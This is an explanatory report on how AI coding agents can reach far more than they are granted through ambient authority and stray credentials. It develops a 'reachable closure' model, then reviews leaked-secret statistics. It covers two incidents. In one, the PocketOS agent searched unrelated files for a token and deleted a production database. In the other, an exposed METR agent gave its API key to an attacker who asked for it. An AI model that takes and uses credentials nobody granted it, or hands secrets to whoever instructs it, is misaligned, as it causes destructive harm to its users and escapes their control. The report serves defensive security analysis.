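# Ambient authority and transitive access: what an AI agent can reach beyond what it was granted

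## Permission, authority and what an agent can reach

An AI agent is a language model together with software that gives it tools. The model produces text, and the software treats certain passages as instructions to run a command, open a file, send an email or call an outside service. The software carries out each instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. A coding agent works mostly through a shell, a program that runs typed commands, so it can run nearly anything a developer could run from the same shell.

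Most systems that an agent might call require a credential, which is proof of a right to act. An API key is a long string of characters that a service issues to a customer and then accepts from any program that sends it. A token serves the same purpose but usually has a scope, which limits the resources and operations it covers, and often an expiry date. A cloud role is a named set of permissions at a company that rents out computers, and programs running under the role receive temporary keys from that company. Many credentials work as bearer tokens. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, describes these as random strings that stand for an authorization to whoever bears them. They are quick to check, but anyone who obtains the string can pass the check.

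An agent's grant is the set of tools and permissions it is given by whoever sets it up. But the computer it runs on usually holds other credentials too, which people and programs keep there for their own purposes. According to Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model*, most teams fall back on access patterns they already know, such as long-lived API keys in environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from whatever started it. (Auth0 sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.) A stray credential is a working credential that an agent can read but that nobody gave it for its task. It may give access to a system that holds more credentials. Computer security has had terms for the gap between what a program is given and what it can reach since the 1970s, long before language models.

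### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, gives the standard definitions. A permission is a direct right to perform an action on an object under the access rules at a given moment. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, either directly through its permissions or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs.

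Their example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file /etc/passwd, where Unix systems list user accounts. Only Alice has permission to read the file, but Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob, and Alice's code sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. That authority depends on Alice's two permissions and on what Alice's code does, which no table of access rights shows.

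Alan Karp, who edits the Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, used a web server to make the same point in August 2026, in a mailing-list thread that began with *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a proposal to rename both terms. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but every visitor sees its contents because the server sends them out on request. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp added that if the server's behaviour changes, a visitor's authority changes too, even though the visitor's permission stays the same.

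Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which was about information rather than rights. A user acquires information de jure by using a direct right to it, and de facto by obtaining it, usually with other people's help, without necessarily getting that right. In the paper's example, Baker cannot read Charlie's file, but both can read and write a common mailbox file, so Baker asks Charlie to copy the contents there. Abel, a third user who is allowed to take over Baker's rights, combines the two kinds of acquisition by taking the right to read the mailbox and then reading the copy, which Charlie may have left there believing that only Baker would look.

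Bishop and Snyder noted that reading a copy of a file falls short of reading the file itself, because the copy may be incomplete and won't include later changes to the original. This limitation mostly doesn't apply to credentials, since a copied API key gives access to the same service as the original until someone revokes it. A program that reads a key therefore also gains a permission on a different system from the one where the key was stored.

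In Miller and Shapiro's model, a right to use an object is an unforgeable reference, separate from ordinary data. A program can receive that reference only from another program that already holds it and already has access to the receiver. They summarize this rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the rule fails wherever the system cannot tell passing on a right from passing on data. API keys and bearer tokens are data, so anything that can read a source file, chat message or backup containing them can use them.

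Not every author uses these terms as Miller does. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "authority" for the ceiling that a responsible person declares for an agent, and "technical capability" for what the agent can do with its model, tools, credentials and environment. This is nearly the reverse of Miller's older usage, which the following pages keep.

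### Ambient authority

Two Unix commands that both copy a file show how programs come to have more authority than their work requires. The first is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. As Miller and Shapiro explain, the shell passes `cp` the two file names as strings. A file name gives no right to the file, so `cp` has to open both files itself, and it can do so only because it runs with all the rights of the person who typed the command. Since that person might name any file, `cp` needs at least the authority to use every file the person can read or write.

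The other command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Here the shell opens both files before `cat` starts and gives it two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for open files. On present-day systems `cat` also runs with the user's full rights, but it needs only the descriptors, so the copy would still succeed if those rights were removed.

`cp` relies on ambient authority. Miller and colleagues define this as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens if it judges the visitor worthy. A Unix program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* applies the term to any system that assigns authority by identity or role, which would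 include cloud roles.

The principle of least authority holds that a program should have only the authority its task requires. Miller and Shapiro's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the systems of 2003, it could also read its player's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any rules. Least authority is closely related to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "privilege" there means permission or authority. The difference matters because a web visitor with no permission on a file may still be able to read all of it.

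A shell gives a coding agent the kind of authority that `cp` has: the agent can read any file that the developer's account can read, just by naming it. Narrowing this authority is harder than it was for Solitaire, because a conventional program follows a method fixed in advance, while a language model works out its method during the task. The least authority it needs therefore changes as it works, as Bucci and colleagues observe. In their example, an agent that pays bills the day before they are due needs permission to move money, and the same permission would let it put the money into a risky venture. If the agent instead asks its user before each new permission, the user tires of the questions and starts clicking OK.

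Object-capability systems remove ambient authority by design, because they give a program specific references, as the shell gives `cat` its two open files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) found that some agent designs move in this direction by passing narrowed references between agents instead of shared credentials, but that no framework it reviewed enforces this approach end to end. It also warns that a capability as coarse as "email API" still permits too much.

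### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it the right to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost.

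Every check worked as designed. Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its own directory, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. In the capability solution, the user passes the compiler the output file itself, as the shell does for `cat`, so a user who cannot write to the billing file cannot pass it as the output.

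An agent can be in the position of either the compiler or the user in this story. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as the compiler, which holds valid credentials and is tricked into misusing them by outsiders or hostile text. As the user, an agent that isn't allowed to change a company's live website may still be able to submit code to a repository, and an automatic release program with much greater rights then publishes whatever is submitted. In the 2026 thread, Miller classed the confused deputy as one of many bugs of excess authority, in which a participant ends up with more authority than anyone intended. Another such bug occurs when an agent finds a stray credential and uses it, which involves no deception.

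### Bounds on authority

In general, no one can work out exactly what authority a program will end up with, because that depends on everything the programs around it will do. An analyst can compute a bound, which is a set of actions certain to include every action the program will ever be able to cause. The program will never be able to cause an action outside the bound, but it may or may not be able to cause one inside it.

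Miller and Shapiro describe two kinds of bound. An arrangement-only bound uses only the current arrangement of permissions and the rules for changing it. It assumes that each program will do anything its permissions allow, which amounts to treating every program as hostile. A partly behavioural bound adds what the analyst knows about how certain programs behave. Suppose a web server has permission to read a whole disk, but its code only sends files from one public folder. A visitor's possible reach is the whole disk under an arrangement-only bound, but only the public folder under a partly behavioural one.

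Miller, in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis of 2006, set out how the possible calculations compare. Checking present permissions is trivial, and unsafe as a guide, because it misses indirect access. Predicting every permission that a program might later gain is still unsafe, for Bob never needed permission to read the file. For authority itself the thesis gives a chain:

$$\text{eventual authority} \subseteq \text{behaviour-based bound} \subseteq \text{arrangement-only bound}$$

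Eventual authority is what the program will in fact be able to cause, and it is intractable to compute. The arrangement-only bound is safe and easy to compute, but so large that anyone relying on it will reject many harmless set-ups. The behaviour-based bound is the smallest safe bound that an analyst can hope to calculate. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later replaced the thesis's informal definitions with formal ones, based on a small programming language.

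A behaviour-based bound is only as reliable as its assumptions about behaviour, and these go out of date. Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the right to write in its own directory. The problem is worse for language model agents, whose behaviour Bucci and colleagues call "effectively unbounded". The cautious course is to treat the model as hostile when calculating the bound, whatever one believes about it, and to make behavioural assumptions only about the ordinary programs around it, whose code people can read.

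### Reachable closure

The same caution leads to a definition of what an agent can reach through credentials. Let $C_0$ be the credentials the agent holds at the start, including the user account under which it runs. For any set $X$ of credentials, let $R(X)$ be all the credentials that a holder of $X$ can read. Then add these, round by round:

$$C_{n+1} = C_n \cup R(C_n)$$

The process stops when a round adds no new credentials, and $C^*$ is the resulting set. The reachable closure is the list of all actions that the systems permit a holder of $C^*$ to take. A hop is a step in which a credential already held yields another.

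$C^*$ is a fixed point, because another round gives back the same set, and it is the least fixed point that contains $C_0$. The agent can obtain every credential in $C^*$ through a chain of hops from $C_0$. The set of all credentials in the company is also a fixed point, but it may include many that the agent could never obtain. If the number of credentials is finite, the procedure must stop, since each round except the last adds at least one. Defining $R$ on sets allows for hops that need two credentials at once, such as one to open an archive and another to decrypt it.

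The definition assumes that gaining a credential never removes another. But tokens expire and administrators revoke them, so a closure holds only for a particular moment. If the agent can also create credentials or change permissions, the set may grow while the analyst is computing it. Whether the calculation then ends depends on the rules for creating and passing on rights. Those rules are the subject of the take-grant model, which Bishop and Snyder built on.

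In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, under the developer's own account. The developer has given the agent permission to edit one project's files and run its tests. Six places matter in this example: the agent's shell, another project's environment file, a storage bucket (a file store at a cloud provider), a deployment service that releases new versions of the company's program, the customer database, and the payroll system.

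| Round | Credential in hand | What it permits | Credential found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's account | Reading and changing the developer's files from the shell | A storage key, in the environment file |
| 1 | Storage key | Reading everything in the bucket | A deployment token, in a saved build configuration |
| 2 | Deployment token | Replacing the company's program and reading its settings | The database password, in the settings |
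| 3 | Database password | Reading, changing and deleting customer records | None |

After three hops, the closure $C^*$ has four members, including deleting the customer records, even though the agent was set up to edit one project. The closure doesn't include access to payroll, because none of the places the agent can reach holds a payroll password.

Each hop follows the rules of the system where it happens. For example, the laptop permits the account to read the environment file, and the storage service permits the key's holder to read the bucket, but no system's permission table contains the whole chain. Miller and Shapiro remarked that permission is relative to a frame of reference while authority is not. The laptop's operating system treats the storage key as forty characters in a text file, so its permissions don't show that reading the file also gives access to the bucket.

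Small changes in permissions greatly change what the agent can reach. If the storage key doesn't cover the folder with the build configuration, the agent can't reach anything from round 2 onward. If the agent runs under its own account and that account can't read the environment file, the chain never begins.

Suppose next that the database refuses connections from outside the company's network. The agent can still read the password, but can't use it from the laptop. However, the deployment token lets the agent replace a program that runs inside the network, and the replacement could query the database and pass back the answers, as Alice does for Bob. An analyst who followed only credentials would miss this route, so a safe estimate of the agent's authority has to include the programs that can act for it as well as the keys it can find. Finally, suppose the deployment service releases nothing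 until a second person approves it. An analyst who is willing to rely on that behaviour can take the customer records off the list, for as long as the approval step works as described and the token can't switch it off.

The idea has precedents. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied "identity snowball" attacks, in which an intruder on one computer uses the privileges of the people logged in there to move to other computers, then repeats the process from those. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization among language-model agents, reports that graph-based work measures the "blast radius" of an action as the set of all resources a subject can access in a permission graph. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) similarly defines an "escalation closure" as a least set, but uses it to measure how far an agent may escalate under a ceiling fixed by its user. Such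 a ceiling does not limit the access that stray credentials provide.

### Grant or closure

Suppose the company in the example wants to sort its agents into classes by how dangerous they are, so it can watch the dangerous ones more closely. The coding agent belongs near the bottom if the company considers only its grant, which lets it edit one project, but at the top if the company considers its closure, which includes deleting the customer records.

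Somebody chose the grant and can answer for it, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. The closure may grow overnight because a colleague in another team saved a configuration file in the wrong bucket. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* holds that an agent's technical abilities do not widen its permissions, and proposes enforcing the declared limit at the point where a protected action takes place. Where such a checkpoint exists, the grant accurately describes what the agent can do. The example has no such checkpoint, because the storage service, the deployment service and the database each accept a valid credential and none has a copy of the grant to check against.

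Classifying an agent by its closure reflects the harm that could follow if the agent makes a mistake or someone deceives it, because that harm depends on what its credentials open and hardly at all on what anyone meant it to do. But this classification could barely distinguish one agent from another if ordinary offices leave so many credentials accessible that nearly every agent can reach nearly everything. Whether to classify agents by grant or by closure therefore depends on how often they can reach working credentials and how much further access those credentials give.

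## PocketOS: a coding agent and a token left in a file

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job. Because the chain of access had only one step, and both PocketOS and its hosting provider have published accounts, readers can work out how much the outcome depended on the token and how much on the agent.

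### The deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its programs and data at Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, where a service stores its data.

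To delete a volume, the agent needed a credential for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. It searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line program. The agent sent the token with a single `volumeDelete` request, and the API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

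The volume held production data that customers depended on. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. A model composes such a reply afterwards from the record of the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

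Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026) dates the recovery to Sunday in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and Tom's Hardware describes it as "apparently in full" in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane were in contact. That figure excludes the wait before they were in contact. Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

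### Where the two accounts differ

Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quoted its documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". By this account, the single request destroyed the data and every recent copy. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by its employee Abdelwahab, describes two sets of backups. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not they do. The agent's request set off a chain of deletions that, in Abdelwahab's words, made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

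The recovery shows that a usable copy survived, so Crane was wrong to think the data was gone. But Crane could not see that copy or restore from it, so for a weekend the effect was the same as if the data had been gone.

The accounts conflict more sharply over the token. Crane says that the process of creating it gave no warning that it could delete volumes, that Railway didn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", root being the account with full control of a Unix system. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, and that this one had the widest scope Railway offers. He concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option produced a token with more access than the work required.

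Railway's earlier statements support Crane on the lack of clarity. When Railway (2026) announced a new login system in January, it said that customers who connected outside services had until then created a token by hand and had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". In the support thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had not realized that workspace tokens and account tokens were different, and got the program working by switching to the broader kind. Railway is right that tokens could be limited to particular environments and resources, but Crane is largely right that they could not be limited to particular operations.

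The token was a stray credential, because Crane made it for managing domains and the agent found it on disk. By either account, nobody granted it to the agent, although Cooper's statement to ABC News described an AI "granted a fully permission API token".

### The same agent with each kind of token

Railway's *Public API* lists four kinds of access, from broadest to narrowest. An account token can do anything its owner may do, in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace is a team's shared area and contains projects. A workspace token covers everything in one workspace. A project token covers one environment of one project, such as staging.

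The fourth kind uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an application's access on a consent screen without handing over a password or key. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists access levels called viewer, member and admin, and the user picks which workspaces or projects to share. If an application asks for more access than the user's own role allows, it gets only that role's access.

Suppose that the agent, its task and the files on the laptop stay exactly as they were, and only the token in the file changes:

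| Token in the file | What the agent could reach at Railway | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything Crane could reach, in all workspaces | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project, for production | The production environment of one project | Probably, since the documentation mentions no limit on operations |
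| Project, for staging | The staging environment of the same project | No |
| OAuth, viewer level | What a viewer can see in the chosen workspaces or projects | No |
| OAuth, admin level | The chosen workspaces or projects, with an administrator's rights | Yes, while the token is valid |

The reachable closure shrinks greatly down the table, from every workspace to a view of one project, even though the agent stays the same. But a narrower token might not have saved the database. Crane needed to manage web domains, and if those belonged to the live service, the narrowest suitable project token would have been one for production. That token would have protected PocketOS's other projects but left the production volume exposed. The work required a token that could only change domains, and no scope in Railway's table is limited to that.

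OAuth comes closest to limiting operations. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee explained that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service, and that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". OAuth access tokens also expire after an hour, according to Railway's instructions for agents, so one left in a file would soon be useless. The expiry doesn't help if the file also holds a refresh token, which an application can exchange for new access tokens.

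The wider tokens could also have given access to services outside Railway, because customers often store keys for those services in their Railway environment variables. An intruder who broke into Railway in October 2026 obtained some customers' variables, and Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, believe that the intruder wanted the keys to AI providers among them. An agent with Crane's account token might have been able to read such variables too, which would have been a second hop. The PocketOS agent didn't need a second hop, and neither account of the incident lists the other credentials on the machine, so nobody outside the company can work out everything the agent could have reached.

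### Three causes

The agent could read the token, the token's scope was too wide for its purpose, and the agent chose to use it. If any one of these had been different, the database would not have been lost that Friday. Different companies are responsible for fixing these problems, and Railway's later changes address some more fully than others.

The agent could read the token because it had the ambient authority of the developer's shell. Railway can't change that, but PocketOS could have prevented it by running the agent under a separate account with no access to the file. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends something similar in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, where he says an agent should have its own account with minimal rights.

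Railway can reduce the number of tokens left in files. Abdelwahab recommends its remote MCP server (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside services), where the user logs in through a browser and the agent works with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, with no token stored in a file. His claim that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. Railway was already promoting the server the day before the deletion, and by Abdelwahab's own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safeguards by calling the API directly.

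Railway also tells coding agents on a user's machine to use its command-line program, which saves a login session on that machine. Since early April, the tokens behind that login have renewed automatically (Railway, 2026). Someone who deletes a forgotten API token may therefore leave another working credential on the same disk.

In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) introduced a page where administrators can see and revoke every workspace token. Previously, only the person who created a token could do so. The page helps teams find forgotten tokens, but the PocketOS token was an account token, which the announcement doesn't cover. That token also would not have expired on its own. Years earlier, an anonymous customer had posted *Add expiration for tokens*, asking for command-line tokens that expire after a set time, and Railway marked the request as planned. Railway did cancel every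 user's tokens at once in October 2026, in response to the intrusion.

On scope, Abdelwahab promised to revisit how customers create tokens. The documentation now describes the account token as the broadest kind, and the instructions for agents say to choose the narrowest token sufficient for the task. These steps make a good choice more likely, but they do not provide the domains-only token that PocketOS needed.

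Railway's changes couldn't stop an agent from trying a token it had found, since the model and the coding tool belong to other companies. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules were supposed to prevent destructive actions. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, so read literally, it didn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the services receiving the requests have to enforce the limits.

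Railway's most prominent change, in *Changelog #0288*, gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API. The dashboard had always allowed this, but the API had deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says that backup deletions are now delayed too. The change addresses none of the three causes. An agent that finds an account token can still order a deletion, but the owner now has two days to notice. Railway has removed one action from the closure, the instant and permanent deletion of a volume, for every token holder.

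The delay doesn't help when someone destroys data from inside the database, because the volume itself isn't deleted. A later customer, docrocket-mad, lost production data this way and had to ask Railway to look for a disaster backup (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The delay also doesn't stop an agent from reading or copying records it shouldn't see.

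### A careless person with the same files

Several people saw nothing new in the incident. flyingpenguin's *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground* treats it as an old failure of key handling, and mocks Crane's remark that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. In the Railway support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply to sungkhum said customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. On this view, a tired developer with the same laptop could have sent the same request.

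This is correct as a statement about authority. The token would have opened the same systems to a person as to the agent, so a bound calculated from permissions alone is identical for both. But a person and an agent may not be equally likely to use that access. Abdelwahab argues that people who type a command know why they are typing it and tend to stop and ask for help once something has gone wrong, whereas an agent works from its interpretation of a task and tends to keep going. In Crane's account, the agent encountered a mismatched credential in a test system, searched the disk for another, and used one made for a different purpose. A developer would probably have asked a colleague about the mismatch.

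If agents commonly behave like this, a token in an obscure file is much less safe than it used to be. PocketOS was implicitly relying on the assumption that nobody working on staging would search unrelated files for a key and try it on a volume. That assumption had apparently held for the people who worked there.

The evidence for a general difference is weak, though. Crane and Railway each had reasons to put the blame elsewhere, and neither published a full log of the agent's steps or compared how often people and agents make such mistakes. Better models have not ended the problem. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored. People also confuse the two environments, so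 this case supports the objection at least as much as the reply.

### METR: a key for anyone who asked

The PocketOS agent acted on its own initiative while working for the company that owned the data. In a separate incident in March 2026, an outsider got a credential from an agent by asking for it. That agent belonged to a researcher at METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR (2026) describes the theft.

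The researcher was running agents on a personal rented computer and directing them through a web page that was meant to be reachable from the internet only after a Google login. AI had written much of the software, which contained a flaw that silently switched the login off, and for several days anyone could open the page. An attacker found it and told an agent to reveal the API key it used to pay for its model, which the agent did. The attacker also set up a separate way to log in to the computer, and over three weeks used the key to run up about $600,000 worth of model usage. This usage was covered by free credits that the model's developer had given METR.

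The free credits help explain why nobody noticed sooner. METR had no bill to watch and could not put a spending limit on the key. Heavy traffic and odd error messages also looked normal, because METR's evaluations regularly use enormous amounts of model output. After staff traced the usage to the researcher's computer, they shut the computer down, replaced every credential on it and revoked all of the researcher's access. They found no sign that the attacker had got any further.

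The attacker began with no permission on METR's account at the model developer. But the agent could read the key and would follow instructions from anyone who reached its page, so every visitor had authority over the account, just as Bob could read Alice's file through the copies she sent. Once the attacker had the key, closing the page was no longer enough to cut off access. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent was a confused deputy, but the compiler only misused its right to write, while the agent gave its credential away. The agent's software needed the key to call the model, but the model never needed to see it. Credential brokers are designed to let the software use a key without exposing it to the model.

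Anyone who can give an agent instructions may therefore be able to reach everything in its closure. For several days, anyone on the internet could instruct METR's agent. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a researcher, O'Reilly, who found hundreds of other agent servers exposed online. O'Reilly found that a visitor could obtain every credential the agent used and send data out through the agent's own connections, where it would look like normal traffic.

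METR's loss was limited to usage charges because the key worked only for public models. METR issues separate keys for sensitive access, such as to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards, and this researcher did not have one. If one of those keys had been in the same place, the same request to the agent could have given a stranger access to an unreleased model.

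## How often working credentials lie in code and configuration

The PocketOS agent found a usable token in a file unrelated to its task. Other agents are more likely to do the same the more working credentials people leave in places that agents read. Researchers were counting these credentials, mostly in public code, long before coding agents existed. They call them secrets, and a hardcoded secret is one written directly into a file.

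Published totals range from about a hundred to tens of millions. The studies cover different places, but they also disagree about what to count.

### How scanners count

Most scanners begin by matching patterns. Amazon's access key identifiers begin with AKIA and Google's API keys with AIza, so a program can look for those letters followed by the right number of characters. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (*How Bad Can It Git?*, 2019) examined about 50 well-known services to build such patterns and found 11 platforms whose keys have a distinctive form. They did not search for passwords, which can be almost any string.

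The patterns used to find credentials also match strings that aren't secret. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) searched container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. One "key" they found 291,949 times was an example from a software library's documentation.

Many scanners therefore test whether a string looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

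$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$. A row of forty x's scores zero, and a random key scores high. Meli and colleagues rejected any match whose entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its type. They also rejected matches that contained a common English word of five letters or more, or a run such as AAAA or ABCD. About 99% of their matches passed, because the patterns were already strict. Filtering matters much more with looser patterns. Dahlmanns and colleagues began with 74,460 distinct matches for cloud-service keys in image files and kept 2,880, after also discarding vague patterns and folders where libraries tend to keep examples.

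The remaining test is to try the key by sending the service a harmless request, such as asking whose key it is, and seeing whether the service accepts it. Only this test gives direct evidence that a key works, but neither of these two academic teams ran it. Meli and colleagues feared that even a harmless request might cost the owner money or expose private data to the researchers. A scanner also needs a separate method for each service. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, counts 1.3 million secrets that it cannot check, including 17,000 that it rates as critical, in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

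Counting only tested keys therefore underestimates the number of working credentials, and counting pattern matches includes many strings that don't grant access to anything. Scanners also miss real secrets. *SecretBench* (2023) provides 97,479 labelled secrets from 818 repositories for developers to evaluate their detection tools.

### Public code

A repository holds a project's files and the record of their earlier versions, and each recorded change is a commit. Meli and colleagues took two samples from GitHub, the largest host of repositories. One was a snapshot from April 2018 of 3,374,973 repositories with open licences, of which 52,117, or 1.5%, contained at least one match. For the other, they searched GitHub for almost six months using terms like `api_key` and found matches in 109,278 of 681,784 repositories, or 16%. That isn't a rate for GitHub as a whole, because the search terms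 determined which files were sampled. Dahlmanns and colleagues cite the study as finding secrets in about 3.5% of four million repositories, which appears to pool the two samples.

Together the samples yielded 201,642 different secrets. Based on reviewers' judgments of 240 candidates in context, the team estimated that 89% of all the secrets were sensitive, meaning that their owners had exposed them unintentionally and at some risk. Only about 12% of the secrets were gone after a day and 19% after 16 days, and a deleted key usually remains in the repository's history. Some services require two strings together, such as an identifier and a matching secret, but this gave little protection because at least 80% of the files in the search sample that leaked one part also leaked another.

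GitGuardian, which continuously monitors public commits to GitHub, found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43%, to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The company also added 105 detectors during the year, which would raise the count by recognizing more kinds of key. It reports that 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored contained a secret. That is more than three times the share in the 2018 snapshot, but the two figures don't show a trend because GitGuardian also looks for passwords and covers many more services.

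Of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022, just over 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. The report's headline applies the 64% figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, but its text applies it only to those confirmed as working. GitGuardian says teams avoid replacing a key because they might break the programs that depend on it.

For working secrets per repository, the best figures come from a security engineer, Marshall, in *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets*. In 2025 Marshall scanned every public repository on GitLab, a smaller rival of GitHub, with a tool set to report only keys that the issuing service accepted. The scan found 17,430, or 0.31 for every 100 repositories. A similar scan of 2.6 million repositories on Bitbucket, another host, found 6,212, or 0.24 per 100. The oldest working key dated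 from a commit made in 2009. (Marshall's article is a guest post on the blog of Truffle Security, whose scanner the study used.)

### Containers, private code and developers' machines

Agents at companies mostly work on private code, which fewer people have studied. Container images give one view of it because they often include a running program's settings. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 8.5% of the images they examined (28,621 of 337,171). Those images contained 3,158 API secrets and 52,107 private keys, which prove the identity of a computer or person.

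GitGuardian later scanned image stores and private GitLab servers that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. It found that 15% of the 23,000 secrets in the images worked, compared with 12% of the 57,000 on the GitLab servers. For cloud credentials alone, the shares were 60% and 47%. GitGuardian concludes that a credential is more likely to work the closer it is to the live service.

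GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian can presumably scan only its customers' internal code, and those customers may not be typical. It also found that 28% of the leaks it recorded in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. An agent that can read a team's chat may therefore find credentials that no code scan covers.

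A theft in November 2025 provides the closest measurement of what an agent with a shell could find. Malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through shared code packages and collected secrets from the machines where people installed them. GitGuardian analysed data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. That is about one working secret for every two machines, though the secrets were probably spread unevenly. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would rarely have removed it.

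The share of machines with more than ten secrets is about 30% in the report's text but 44% on GitGuardian's web page, and the counts in the page's chart support 44%. About 59% of the machines were build servers, which test and package code automatically, so the figures don't describe only laptops. GitGuardian thinks the figures are underestimates because the malicious software did not search agents' memory folders.

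### Files written for agents

Coding agents have introduced instruction files, which describe a project to the agent; skills, which package instructions and scripts that extend what the agent can do; and MCP configuration files, which list the outside services it may call. GitGuardian points out that MCP setup guides often show the key typed directly into the configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

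Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also store keys in a settings file inside a project. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that when a user permanently approves a command, the program saves the exact command in that file, including any key in the command. Lakera looked for such files in packages newly published on npm, the main store of shared JavaScript code. Radware's *The New .env* covers instruction files on GitHub. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled a tenth of a large skill marketplace.

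| Kind of file | Number examined | Number with a credential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
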